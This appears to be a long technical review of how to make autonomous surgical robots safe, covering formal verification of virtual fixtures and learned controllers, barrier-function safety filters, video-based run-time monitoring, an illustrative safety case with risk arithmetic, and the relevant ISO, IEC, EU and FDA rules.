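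Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new algorithm safe in a logic for hybrid systems, which combine the steps of a program with continuous motion. The proof covers any number of flat walls, at any position and angle. It has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the robot. In the model, the algorithm receives the tip's exact position. The surgeon's force changes at a constant rate during each step, and the algorithm receives that rate at the start of the step. A real robot would have to predict the rate, and the prediction could be wrong if the surgeon's hand slipped partway through the step. The proof covers the algorithm but not the program that implements it.

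Flat virtual walls can't follow anatomy closely. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) builds the boundary from a surface model, and its method can check models with almost a million triangles 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments with a tool made for the dVRK, the method significantly improved the accuracy of the cutting path and control of its depth.

### Verifying a controller that pulls back tissue

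*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applied neural network verification to a learned surgical controller. In simulation, the robot grasps the fat covering a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The controller receives seven numbers (the positions of the gripper and its current target, and the distance between them) and whether the gripper is open or closed. Along each of three axes, it can move the gripper 0.5 mm in either direction or leave it still.

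Researchers trained one controller with a penalty for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ, and another without it. They then wrote 11 properties, each covering one workspace limit while the gripper either approaches or lifts the fat. Each property specifies a box of inputs, meaning a range for each input, and requires the network to score an unsafe move below an alternative everywhere in that box. The verifier uses interval propagation to bound the scores and splits the box until it can classify each piece as safe or unsafe. The violation rate is the share of the box that is unsafe.

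| Limit of the workspace | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the spine, approaching | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Lower z limit, approaching | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Upper z limit, approaching | 0% | 29.8% |
| Lower y limit, lifting | 0% | 75.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% |

With the penalty, the controller satisfied nine of the 11 properties everywhere in their boxes. The average was 3.07%, but the worst result was towards the spine, one of the hard structures the researchers most wanted to avoid. They suggest giving more weight to the more important properties in future.

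The penalty had almost no effect on the task. Average tumour exposure was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without. But penalising violations of only some limits could shift violations to the others. A controller trained with penalties on three limits had a 100% violation rate on a fourth.

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of violating a property. This isn't generally true because, as with the learned safe sets described earlier, the robot doesn't visit all states equally often. The robot rarely entered the unsafe states in their 1,000 simulated runs, which is reassuring but isn't proof.

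The list of unsafe inputs may be more useful than the percentage, because a team could program the robot to hand over control before it reaches one of them. Pore and colleagues plan to run the verifier during operation to block unsafe actions.

The fixed 0.5 mm step makes it easier to extend such a proof to the moving robot. If the controller never moves the gripper outwards when it is within 0.5 mm of a limit, and the arm moves exactly as commanded, the gripper can't leave the workspace. However, the controller chooses its actions with some randomness, so proving that an unsafe move never scores highest doesn't prove that the controller never makes it.

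The properties also assume that the organs' positions are known from scans taken before the operation. The researchers chose to ignore contact with soft tissue near the tumour, and the properties limit the position of the gripper but not of the arm behind it.

Several of the same researchers later developed a learned controller for a flexible endoscope used in colonoscopy (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*). Earlier automatic systems steered towards the lumen, the open channel through the colon, and failed when something blocked it or a sharp turn left the camera facing the wall.

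Constrained reinforcement learning limits the total amount of unsafe behaviour during training, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Pore and colleagues avoided it in 2021 because it typically produced poor controllers. Verification is also harder to set up in the colon, because the colon wall bends and shifts as the endoscope advances, so a fixed box of coordinates, like the one around the kidney, would soon be out of date.

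### A filter with a learned model of the robot

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, took the other approach and put a safety filter around unproven controllers. SSP stands for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. It uses a control barrier function, but it learns the equations of motion from demonstrations:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + ε.

Here s is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, a is the commanded velocity and ε is the model's error. A network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons outputs f and g, and a solver adds up the predicted changes over time. This combination is called a neural ordinary differential equation. The command a enters the equation linearly, so the filter can still use a quadratic program.

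Hu and colleagues estimate the model's error in two ways. E_v is the largest error in the predicted rate of change during a run, and E_s is the largest error in the state predicted one step ahead. For the instrument near the vessel, the filter's condition becomes

v − E_v ≥ −γ(d − E_s − 2).

This is the condition from the section on safety filters, with the same v, γ and d, but with measured errors instead of assumed ones.

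The filter has a second constraint, because a learned model may be wrong in states unlike its training data. It keeps the robot within a distance of 0.5 of the nearest demonstrated state:

b(s) = 0.5² − (distance from s to the nearest demonstrated state)².

The distance combines position and orientation. If the positions are in metres, a tip half a metre from every demonstration would still satisfy the constraint, so the constraint might rarely have any effect. A tighter limit could conflict with the no-go zone. If all the demonstrations pass through the space that the zone now occupies, the robot has to move away from them to avoid the zone, and there may be no command that satisfies both constraints.

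Under the theorem, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe as long as the model's future errors stay below E_v and E_s. Hu and colleagues argue that staying near the demonstrations keeps the errors below these bounds, but a finite set of runs can't prove it. The next run could always produce a larger error than any seen so far, and the runs are no longer exchangeable once the filter starts to change the robot's path.

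Their measurements show the effect of such changes. The largest rate error in a run was four times as high with the filter as without it for one needle-reaching controller, and 11 times as high for a controller that moved a block between pegs, though it fell in some other tests. The conformal method of Hsu and Tsukamoto has the same weakness, but it at least attaches a probability to its bound when the runs are exchangeable.

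### What happened in simulation and on the dVRK

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks, with a sphere or a cylinder as the no-go zone. They used three controllers, which were a policy trained by reinforcement learning with demonstrations, a diffusion policy, and a path follower based on a Lyapunov function. Each figure in the table is an average over 60 runs. A safe completion is a run in which the robot finished the task without entering the zone.

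| Task and zone | Controller | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Safe completions, no filter | Safe completions, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach a needle, cylinder | Diffusion policy | 58% | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Reach a needle, cylinder | Path follower | 92% | 17% | 8% | 27% |
| Pick up a needle, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
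| Pick up a needle, cylinder | Diffusion policy | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Move a block between pegs, sphere | Diffusion policy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The filter made a large difference and added only a few milliseconds of computation. Some runs still ended in a collision, however. The theorem rules out every collision, so in those runs either an assumption failed or the program didn't implement the filter exactly.

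Timing may be one cause. The learned model works in 0.1-second steps. If the arm holds each command for that long, a gain above 10 per second can carry the tip into the zone in a single step, even with a perfect model. Hu and colleagues tried gains of up to 25 on a simple path and found that higher gains left a smaller margin. They warn that a high gain may leave the robot too little room to compensate for delays and model errors.

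In about 83% of its runs, the diffusion policy that picked up a needle avoided the no-go zone but didn't finish the task. Without a no-go zone, the same policy succeeded 99% of the time. The filter probably pushed the robot into positions that no demonstration covered, and from which the policy couldn't recover.

A real dVRK had to pick up a needle or a piece of gauze with a virtual sphere or cylinder in its way. The reinforcement-learning controller entered this obstacle in all ten trials without the safety filter and in none of the ten with it. The learned model and the controller came straight from simulation, so this is encouraging evidence that both transfer to the real arm, but zero collisions in ten trials is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 26%.

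In another test, the robot cut along a planned path on an artificial lung with a tumour. The path crossed a spherical zone with a radius of 90 mm, and the filter steered the instrument round the zone and back to the path. A detour only adds a little time when the robot is reaching for a needle, but it changes the cut when the robot is cutting. The new path might pass through the tumour or leave part of it behind, and a constraint on the tip's position can't rule out either.

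### Using the camera image directly

A robot can check some requirements in the camera image, without a map of the anatomy. In *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a controller steers the laparoscope, the camera that the surgeon sees through. It predicts the effect of each camera movement and uses a barrier condition to keep the target in view. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty, and the controller adjusts its caution to match. The guarantee that the target stays in view is probabilistic and relies on an approximation.

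The method was tested on the Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, in a lymph node dissection task with several targets in sequence. The target was visible more than 99.9% of the time, and tracking errors were over 77% lower than with the comparison methods. At that rate, the target would be out of view for less than about seven seconds in a two-hour operation. Losing the view is less serious than cutting a vessel, as long as the instruments stop moving when it happens.

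Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2025), in *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, monitored 15 minutes of a real stomach cancer operation using the surgeon's video. The da Vinci's manufacturer doesn't give researchers access to the robot's sensors, so the team connected a computer to the video output. A neural network labelled the instruments in each image, and a separate program checked the rule "all four instruments are always in view", written in temporal logic. They did not show the surgeon any warnings.

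The system was fast enough to keep up with the video, which provides a new image every 40 milliseconds. Processing each image took at most 36 milliseconds. Checking the rule took no more than 6.1 milliseconds of that, so most of the time went on recognising the instruments.

Recognition was less reliable. In 30 sampled images, the network made 14 errors in 120 judgements about whether an instrument was present, eight of them about the suction tool. The researchers suspect the network made these errors because it had been trained on a different operation, the removal of the oesophagus.

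The rule was an even bigger problem. The expert who labelled the 30 images could see the forceps in only 11, so at least 19 images broke the rule. Even a perfect network would have sounded the alarm for most of the operation. A more useful rule might apply only while an instrument is moving or delivering heat.

### Who draws the no-go zone?

The filter on the dVRK received the position and size of each zone in advance. Hu and colleagues leave detecting zones from images to future work. Pore and colleagues took the anatomy from scans, and the skull-base robot relied on walls the surgeon had planned.

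If a camera has to find the vessel instead, it may place the zone slightly wrong or miss the vessel. A larger error allowance, which a team can calculate by conformal prediction, helps with a misplaced zone but not with a missed vessel, because then there is no zone to enlarge. Blood and fat make both mistakes more likely. Gogoladze and colleagues monitored whether instruments were in view partly because detecting collisions with vital structures is still challenging for image recognition.

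One alternative is to specify where the instrument may go instead of where it may not, as the skull-base robot does. This protects an unidentified vessel as long as it lies outside the permitted volume. The surgeon could confirm that volume on the screen before each stage. The approach works best when the volume is small, and the surgeon would have to redraw it as the dissection exposes new tissue, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

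### Zones that move

Moving tissue is easiest to handle when the motion is regular. A controller can prepare for much of a heart's motion because the heartbeat repeats, but it can't prepare in the same way for tissue that slips out of a gripper. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* designs a controller that follows a beating heart, and a barrier function that proves the tool stays within an allowed distance and orientation of it. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot* also develops a virtual fixture for a beating heart, and implements its controllers on a first-generation da Vinci.

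A no-go zone can also appear around an instrument that is already in place. Suppose suction clears some blood and reveals a vessel 1 mm from the tip. If the zone extends 2 mm from the vessel, the tip is now 1 mm inside it, and a theorem that assumes the robot starts in a safe state no longer applies. Kouskoulas and colleagues point out that their algorithm can remove a wall at any time, but can add one only if the tip is on its safe side. A barrier filter with a gain of 2 per second would make the tip retreat at 2 mm/s or more. That is reasonable if the instrument is empty, but could tear tissue if it is holding some.

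### More than the tip

The filter constrains only the position of the tip, but the shaft can injure tissue too, often outside the camera's view. A laparoscopic instrument pivots where it enters the body. If the tip moves 10 mm sideways, the point on the shaft halfway between the entry point and the tip moves about 5 mm in the same direction. A filter that moves the tip away from a vessel can therefore press the shaft into an organ.

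In the needle-picking tests, a collision meant the robot's tip had touched the no-go zone, so a run could count as safe even if the needle in its gripper had passed through the zone.

A filter can cover the whole instrument by adding a constraint for each of several points along the shaft, and for the needle once the robot has grasped it. The geometry is simple for a straight shaft, which lies on the line from the entry point to the instrument's wrist. But every extra constraint makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all, and the robot still needs the positions of the organs beside the shaft.

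Distance is also a poor guide to force. A gripper can stay well outside every no-go zone and still pull hard enough to tear what it holds. Gogoladze and colleagues asked 32 surgeons which events a warning system should monitor. Excessive force on tissue was the most common choice, picked by 81%, followed by collision with a vital structure, picked by 75%. But they couldn't monitor force on the da Vinci without its sensor data.

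Robots with a force sensor can also respond to the force they measure. Yip and Das describe the Steady Hand robot for eye surgery, which pushes back against the surgeon in proportion to the force at the tool's tip. A filter could treat a force limit as another barrier, provided the robot can predict how each movement will change the force.

### When stopping isn't safe

The skull-base robot always has a safe command available because its walls don't move and it can stop the tool. Many filters rely on a similar fallback, but a surgical robot can still cause harm after it has stopped, as described in the section on handover.

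A needle in tissue also restricts how the robot can move to safety. A curved needle can move along its own arc without tearing the tissue, but not sideways, and a barrier filter may well choose a sideways velocity. Hu and colleagues had a dVRK push a needle along a planned arc through a training board, but they didn't include a no-go zone in that test, so it didn't show what their filter would do.

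The redesigned virtual fixture is a better model for this stage. It changes the speed but never the direction, so a needle moving along its arc would stay on it. A guide like the one for the drill could also keep the needle on the arc if the controller commanded a motion off it. If a vessel moved towards the needle, the robot could back out along the same arc, or open the gripper and leave the needle for the surgeon. However, backing out helps little once the needle has pierced the vessel.

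## What evidence would justify use on patients?

A regulator or hospital needs an argument, such as a safety case, that connects the proofs, error bounds and test results to the risk to a patient. A safety case starts with a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also states the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the type of patient and instrument.

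*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) sets out part of a safety case for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims or evidence supporting it. Medical regulators are already familiar with safety cases. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that infusion pump manufacturers submit them.

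### A safety case for one needle insertion

Suppose a robot drives a curved suturing needle through tissue near an artery. The surgeon confirms the artery's position on the screen, chooses where the needle should enter and leave, and watches the robot work. The main claim is that the needle and instrument stay at least 2 mm from the artery during the insertion.

A safety filter checks every command from the learned controller. The team has proved that the filter keeps the needle and instrument out of the no-go zone if the zone is in the right place and the arm and tissue move as the filter's model predicts, within a stated error. Some events are outside that proof, such as the needle slipping in the gripper. For these, the robot has an alarm and a backup that holds the needle still or withdraws it along its own arc until the surgeon takes over. The main claim therefore depends on four smaller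 ones:

| Claim | Evidence | How it can fail | Illustrative probability per insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The no-go zone covers everything within 2 mm of the real artery | Conformal bound on location errors, with each patient as one case | Misplaced zone | 5% |
| The model's error stays within its bound | Recorded motion in phantoms and animals | Model error beyond its bound | 0.1% |
| The alarm sounds in time when something happens that the filter can't handle | Trials with deliberately caused faults | Missed alarm | 0.1% |
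| After an alarm, the backup protects the artery until the surgeon has control | Tests of the backup and timed takeovers | Failed backup | 0.1% |

The percentages are invented for illustration. The proof has no percentage because it shows what follows if the first two claims are true. The team still needs evidence that the program on the robot matches the algorithm in the proof.

### Adding up the risks

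If the four claims cover every way of breaching the margin, a breach requires at least one of the four failures. The probability of a breach is then at most the sum of their probabilities:

5% + 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% = 5.3%.

This is a union bound, so it holds even if the failures are related. Eliminating the last three failures would lower the total only to 5%, while reducing the probability of the first to 1% would lower it to 1.3%. Measuring the artery's position in the 99 or more people needed for a 1% conformal bound may therefore help patients more than spending a year improving the proof of the filter.

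The small terms matter more over a whole operation. Suppose the robot makes 20 insertions and the team locates the artery once, at the start. The zone is then either right or wrong for all 20, so its 5% chance of being wrong counts once. The other failures can happen at each insertion, so their 0.3% counts 20 times. The total is 5% + 20 × 0.3% = 11%.

The terms must also be the same kind of claim. Bounds from test runs hold with a stated confidence, so the team should use the stricter version of the conformal bound, which also holds with a stated confidence. But if each of four bounds holds with 95% confidence, the team can be sure of only 80% confidence that all four hold. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 98.75%, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 0.1% bound from 2,995 to 4,380.

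### Why multiplying the risks is unsafe

The sum assumes that the alarm never catches a misplaced zone. If tests show that the alarm misses 2% of problems, the team might multiply the 5% chance of a misplaced zone by 2% and claim that a misplaced zone goes unnoticed in only 0.1% of insertions.

That calculation assumes the alarm works as well when the zone is misplaced as at other times. But if the alarm uses the same camera, blood on the lens could cause both the misplaced zone and the missed alarm. If the alarm misses half of the misplaced zones, the true figure is 2.5%, or 25 times the team's estimate. The surgeon may not notice the error either, because she is looking at the same image.

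The correct calculation multiplies the probability of a misplaced zone by the probability of a missed alarm given that the zone is misplaced. To show with 95% confidence that the second probability is below 2%, the team would need 149 misplaced zones without a missed alarm. If zones are misplaced in 5% of operations, the team would need about 2,980 operations to observe that many. The team could instead misplace zones deliberately in a phantom, but would then have to show that the alarm responds to these errors as it would to real ones. A separate sensor for the alarm, such as ultrasound, would make a shared failure less likely.

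### A breach is not an injury

A conformal bound can fail without harming the patient. If the team allows for a location error of 0.9 mm and the actual error is 1 mm, the needle may pass 1.9 mm from the artery instead of 2 mm. The 5.3% bound limits how often the robot breaches its margin, so the injury rate could be much lower.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its guidance divides that probability into the chance of a hazardous situation and the chance that the situation leads to harm. If one breach in 20 injures the artery, the example's bound of 5.3% on breaches becomes a bound of about 0.27% on injuries from breaches. Multiplying is correct here as long as the one-in-20 rate comes from breaches like those the robot would cause. A rate measured on small breaches would be too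 low for a robot that tended to make large ones.

An injury can also happen without a breach. The needle could tear fragile tissue while staying 5 mm from the artery, or the surgeon could choose the wrong entry point. The 0.27% doesn't include these hazards, so the safety case needs separate claims for them.

The calculation also doesn't establish what risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how often surgeons cause the same injury by hand. If they injure the artery in 0.1% of insertions, a bound of 0.27% can't show that the robot is at least as safe. The comparison needs data on surgeons, and hospitals may never have recorded how close surgeons' needles came to an artery.

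### What the standards and EU laws require

IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical software, sorts software into three classes according to the harm a failure could cause. Manufacturers have to assume that the software will fail when they classify it, so thirty thousand runs without a failure would not put a learned controller in a lower class. An independent safety filter might, because protection outside the software can lower the class, but the filter would then have to meet demanding requirements itself.

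According to Granados and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, most robots for soft-tissue surgery count as medical electrical equipment instead of true robots, because they aren't programmable and can't act autonomously. The standards that apply to them are therefore mostly those for other medical devices. Granados and colleagues welcome IEC 80601-2-77, which deals specifically with surgical robots, but say that standards need more work to keep up with autonomy.

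The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on describing autonomy in terms of who or what generates, selects, executes and monitors each option, as *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains. In the needle example, the surgeon selects the entry and exit points, the robot generates and executes the path between them, and both monitor the result. Stating these roles prevents readers from treating a safety case for the insertion as evidence that the robot can choose where to suture.

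In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers surgical robots, and an independent organisation called a notified body assesses them before sale. The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs this assessment, or a safety component of one. Manufacturers of high-risk systems will also have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

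None of these standards or laws appears to require or rule out a formal proof or a conformal bound. A manufacturer could submit either as evidence, but would also have to show that its assumptions hold in patients. Medicine has no obvious counterpart to F3269, the aviation standard for containing an uncertified controller with a monitor and a backup.

### How the FDA would assess such a robot

The FDA places devices in three classes, and Granados and colleagues report that most approved surgical robots are in class II, the middle one. Manufacturers usually reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires them to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new type of device can use the De Novo pathway. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

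The 510(k) pathway could let autonomy increase in small steps. A manufacturer might first add a warning near vessels, then a filter that slows the instrument, then automatic needle insertion, each time claiming equivalence to the previous version. Granados and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and consider it a risk to patients. They also cite a study of recalled AI-enabled devices, which found that most had recently reached the market, often through this pathway, and had poor clinical validation.

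On 24 September 2026, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) listed draft guidance on applications for surgical robots, along with a public workshop on weighing the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated ones. A week later, the agency made finalising that guidance a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Another priority is to finalise FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft since January 2025 that recommends what applications for AI-enabled devices should contain and how manufacturers should manage risk throughout a device's life.

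In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which could include robots controlled by a diffusion policy or by a program written by a language model. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), risk under the FDA paper's approach would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, so an autonomous needle near an artery would rank high on both.

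The paper calls testing every possible input impractical and suggests assessing such devices more as we assess doctors. A device would first pass benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, and then have to perform well in clinical conditions. However, a surgeon who sutures well in a clean wound can usually cope with some bleeding, while a learned controller trained only on clean wounds may fail when there is any blood. Its benchmarks would therefore need to cover far more conditions than a surgeon's examination does.

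| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Published in 2019 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Published in 2006, amended in 2015 |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Published in 2019 |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Degree of autonomy | Published in 2017, guidance only |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | All medical devices | In application since 2021 |
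| EU AI Act | AI systems, including those in medical devices | In force since 2024, but its high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices |
| FDA guidance on change-control plans | Planned updates to AI-enabled devices | Final, August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Applications and risk management | Draft, January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on surgical robots | Applications | Draft, September 2026 |
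| FDA discussion paper | Generative AI in devices | Published in August 2026, not guidance |

### How autonomous are the robots in use today?

Most of the cleared surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed only assist the surgeon. The da Vinci works this way. Its newest version can let surgeons feel how hard the instruments push and pull, but the surgeon still controls the camera and instruments, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

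Some machines act on tissue by themselves. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. Lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Robots that mill bone and machines that deliver radiation to the brain also carry out a plan a clinician has approved. Granados and colleagues describe a similar system that removes prostate tissue within boundaries the surgeon sets.

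These systems are weak precedents for a learned suturing controller. They follow a plan that people can inspect in advance, and several work on anatomy that is rigid or held in place. The learned controller chooses its movements during the operation, while the tissue is moving. A programmed laser would need little evidence for the second claim in the needle's safety case, because its target barely moves relative to the machine.

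Nordqvist also cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as being at an early stage. The most advanced demonstrations it covers used animals or tissue outside the body.

### From phantom to patient

A team can collect evidence in stages that gradually increase the risk to patients. Granados and colleagues recommend the IDEAL framework for evaluating surgical innovations, whose five stages are idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring. For the needle, the path might look like this:

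1. **Phantom.** The team runs thousands of insertions, causes faults on purpose and times surgeons as they take over.
2. **Tissue outside the body.** Real tissue stretches and tears, which tests the filter's model of motion. It doesn't bleed or breathe.
3. **Live animals.** Bleeding, breathing and a beating heart test the alarm and the backup. The anatomy is still different from a person's.
4. **Shadow use.** The robot's software receives images from real operations and proposes commands, but the surgeon does all the work.
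5. **Supervised use.** The robot makes single insertions in selected patients, and the surgeon approves each one.
6. **Wider use.** The team admits harder cases and continues to monitor results.

Shadow use is especially useful for estimating the 5% term. The software can locate the artery without moving anything, so the team can measure the software's errors in real patients at almost no extra risk, provided the team has another way to find the artery's true position, such as ultrasound. The FDA's discussion paper lists shadow use among the possible sources of clinical evidence for generative AI devices.

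But shadow use can't test the closed loop, because the software's commands don't affect what the camera sees next.

The first supervised trials can detect only common problems. If the robot treats 20 patients without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 14%. At that point, the safety case rests mostly on the earlier stages, careful patient selection and the surgeon's ability to step in.

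A surgeon and a robot working together may not be safer than either would be alone. Granados and colleagues cite research in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the worst results on tasks that involved making decisions. The research wasn't specific to surgery, but it suggests that trials should, where possible, compare the surgeon alone, the robot alone (in phantoms or animals) and the two together.

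### What survives when the controller changes

Developers will want to retrain the controller as they collect more data. Granados and colleagues say that the vast majority of FDA-approved AI software has "locked" weights, which don't change during use, and that any alteration requires another review.

A predetermined change-control plan can avoid some of those reviews. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and how they could affect the device. If the agency accepts the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance also covers which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).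 For example, a plan might allow retraining on more recordings of needle insertion. Extending the controller to cutting would probably fall outside the plan, because cutting introduces new hazards.

The plan doesn't make the old evidence valid for the new controller. In the needle example, each piece of evidence needs its own check:

| Evidence | After retraining only the controller |
|---|---|
| Proof of the safety filter | Still valid, because it covers any command |
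| Proof about the controller's network | The verifier has to run again on the new weights |
| Bound on the artery's location | Still valid if the views of the artery don't change |
| Bound on the model's error | Needs checking, because the new controller may move the needle differently |
| Alarm threshold | Needs recalibration if the alarm depends on the controller's outputs |
| Count of clean test runs | Starts again at zero |
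| Surgeons' takeover times | Probably still valid, unless alarms become more or less frequent |

Evidence about the filter, the artery and the surgeon therefore stays valid longer than evidence about the controller. This favours designs whose safety case rests mostly on the filter.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a system that tracks these dependencies by linking each claim to its evidence and to an estimate of the effort needed to produce that evidence again. After a change, the system labels the affected claims valid, invalid or uncertain, and the team begins with those that matter most for safety or are easiest to repair. A monitor can also reopen a claim during operation, for example if sensor readings violate an assumption or confidence falls below 95%.

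So far, only the part before deployment has been put into practice. The software rewrites the safety argument when results from one of the two verification tools change, but people still link the other tool's results by hand. This still improves on most current practice, which a survey cited in the paper found to be largely manual, expensive and prone to error. The survey also found that teams tend to be too pessimistic when they assess a change, so they may discard evidence that is still valid.

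Frequent updates also bring back the problem of testing many candidates. Suppose a plan requires every new version to complete 299 runs without a failure. If the manufacturer submits 12 versions in a year, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each attempt.

A controller that learns during operations is even harder to test, because it has no fixed version. Granados and colleagues recommend standard protocols for updating and validating these systems, with spot checks by regulators, mandatory audit trails and automatic checks for declining performance. In the needle example, the robot could record what it learns in each operation and apply it only after the new version has passed its tests.

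### The debate over regulation and surgeons' oversight

Granados and colleagues, most of them at King's College London and its associated hospitals, published their proposals in *Frontiers in Science* in May 2026. Besides the measures for adaptive systems, they suggest that highly autonomous robots may need to move to class III. They want trials to use standard measures of error, bias and reliability, and to study how surgical teams work with the robot. They also expect AI systems to give several options for the next step, each with a probability of success, for the surgeon to choose from.

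The surgeon's authority is central to these proposals. In the journal's summary, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, senior author Prokar Dasgupta says that surgeons must remain the chief decision-makers. That arrangement works for choices such as where to place the needle, but it can't protect the artery during a fast movement because the surgeon may need several seconds to take over.

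In one of the commentaries published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health say AI could standardise surgery and improve results, but they want safeguards so that surgeons can keep innovating and develop the judgement to oversee autonomous systems. Standard procedures make a robot easier to test, but when surgeons innovate, they use it in situations that the tests didn't cover.

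Their concern about judgement also affects the fourth claim in the safety case. If a robot makes 95% of a hospital's needle insertions, trainees will get far less practice, and the surgeons who take over in a crisis may be less skilled than those who took part in the original takeover tests. The team would have to repeat those tests every few years even if the robot never changed.

Russell H. Taylor, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, emphasizes technical limits more. He argues that surgeons and robots need a shared understanding of the situation, clear communication of the surgeon's intent, and models of each patient that keep the robot within protective boundaries. His approach is closest to the no-go zones and safety filters in the example, and it depends on the same difficult step of placing the boundary correctly in each patient.

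In a third commentary, Michail Koutentakis and colleagues at the Robotic Global Surgical Society call for coordinated international governance that can adapt as surgical practice changes.

Regulators also have to decide how much evidence to require before a robot reaches patients and how much can come later. In a discussion paper, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and that the agency is taking comments until 19 October.

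The trade makes sense only if monitoring finds failures quickly. Granados and colleagues note that critics think existing databases of device incidents capture AI-specific failures poorly. If a robot injures one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 operations is 63%. If hospitals report only half of such injuries, the chance that the regulator receives even one report is 39%. Recording every breach automatically would give an earlier warning, because breaches are more common than injuries. But a robot that is wrong about where the artery is will also miscalculate its distance from it, so the recordings need an independent check.
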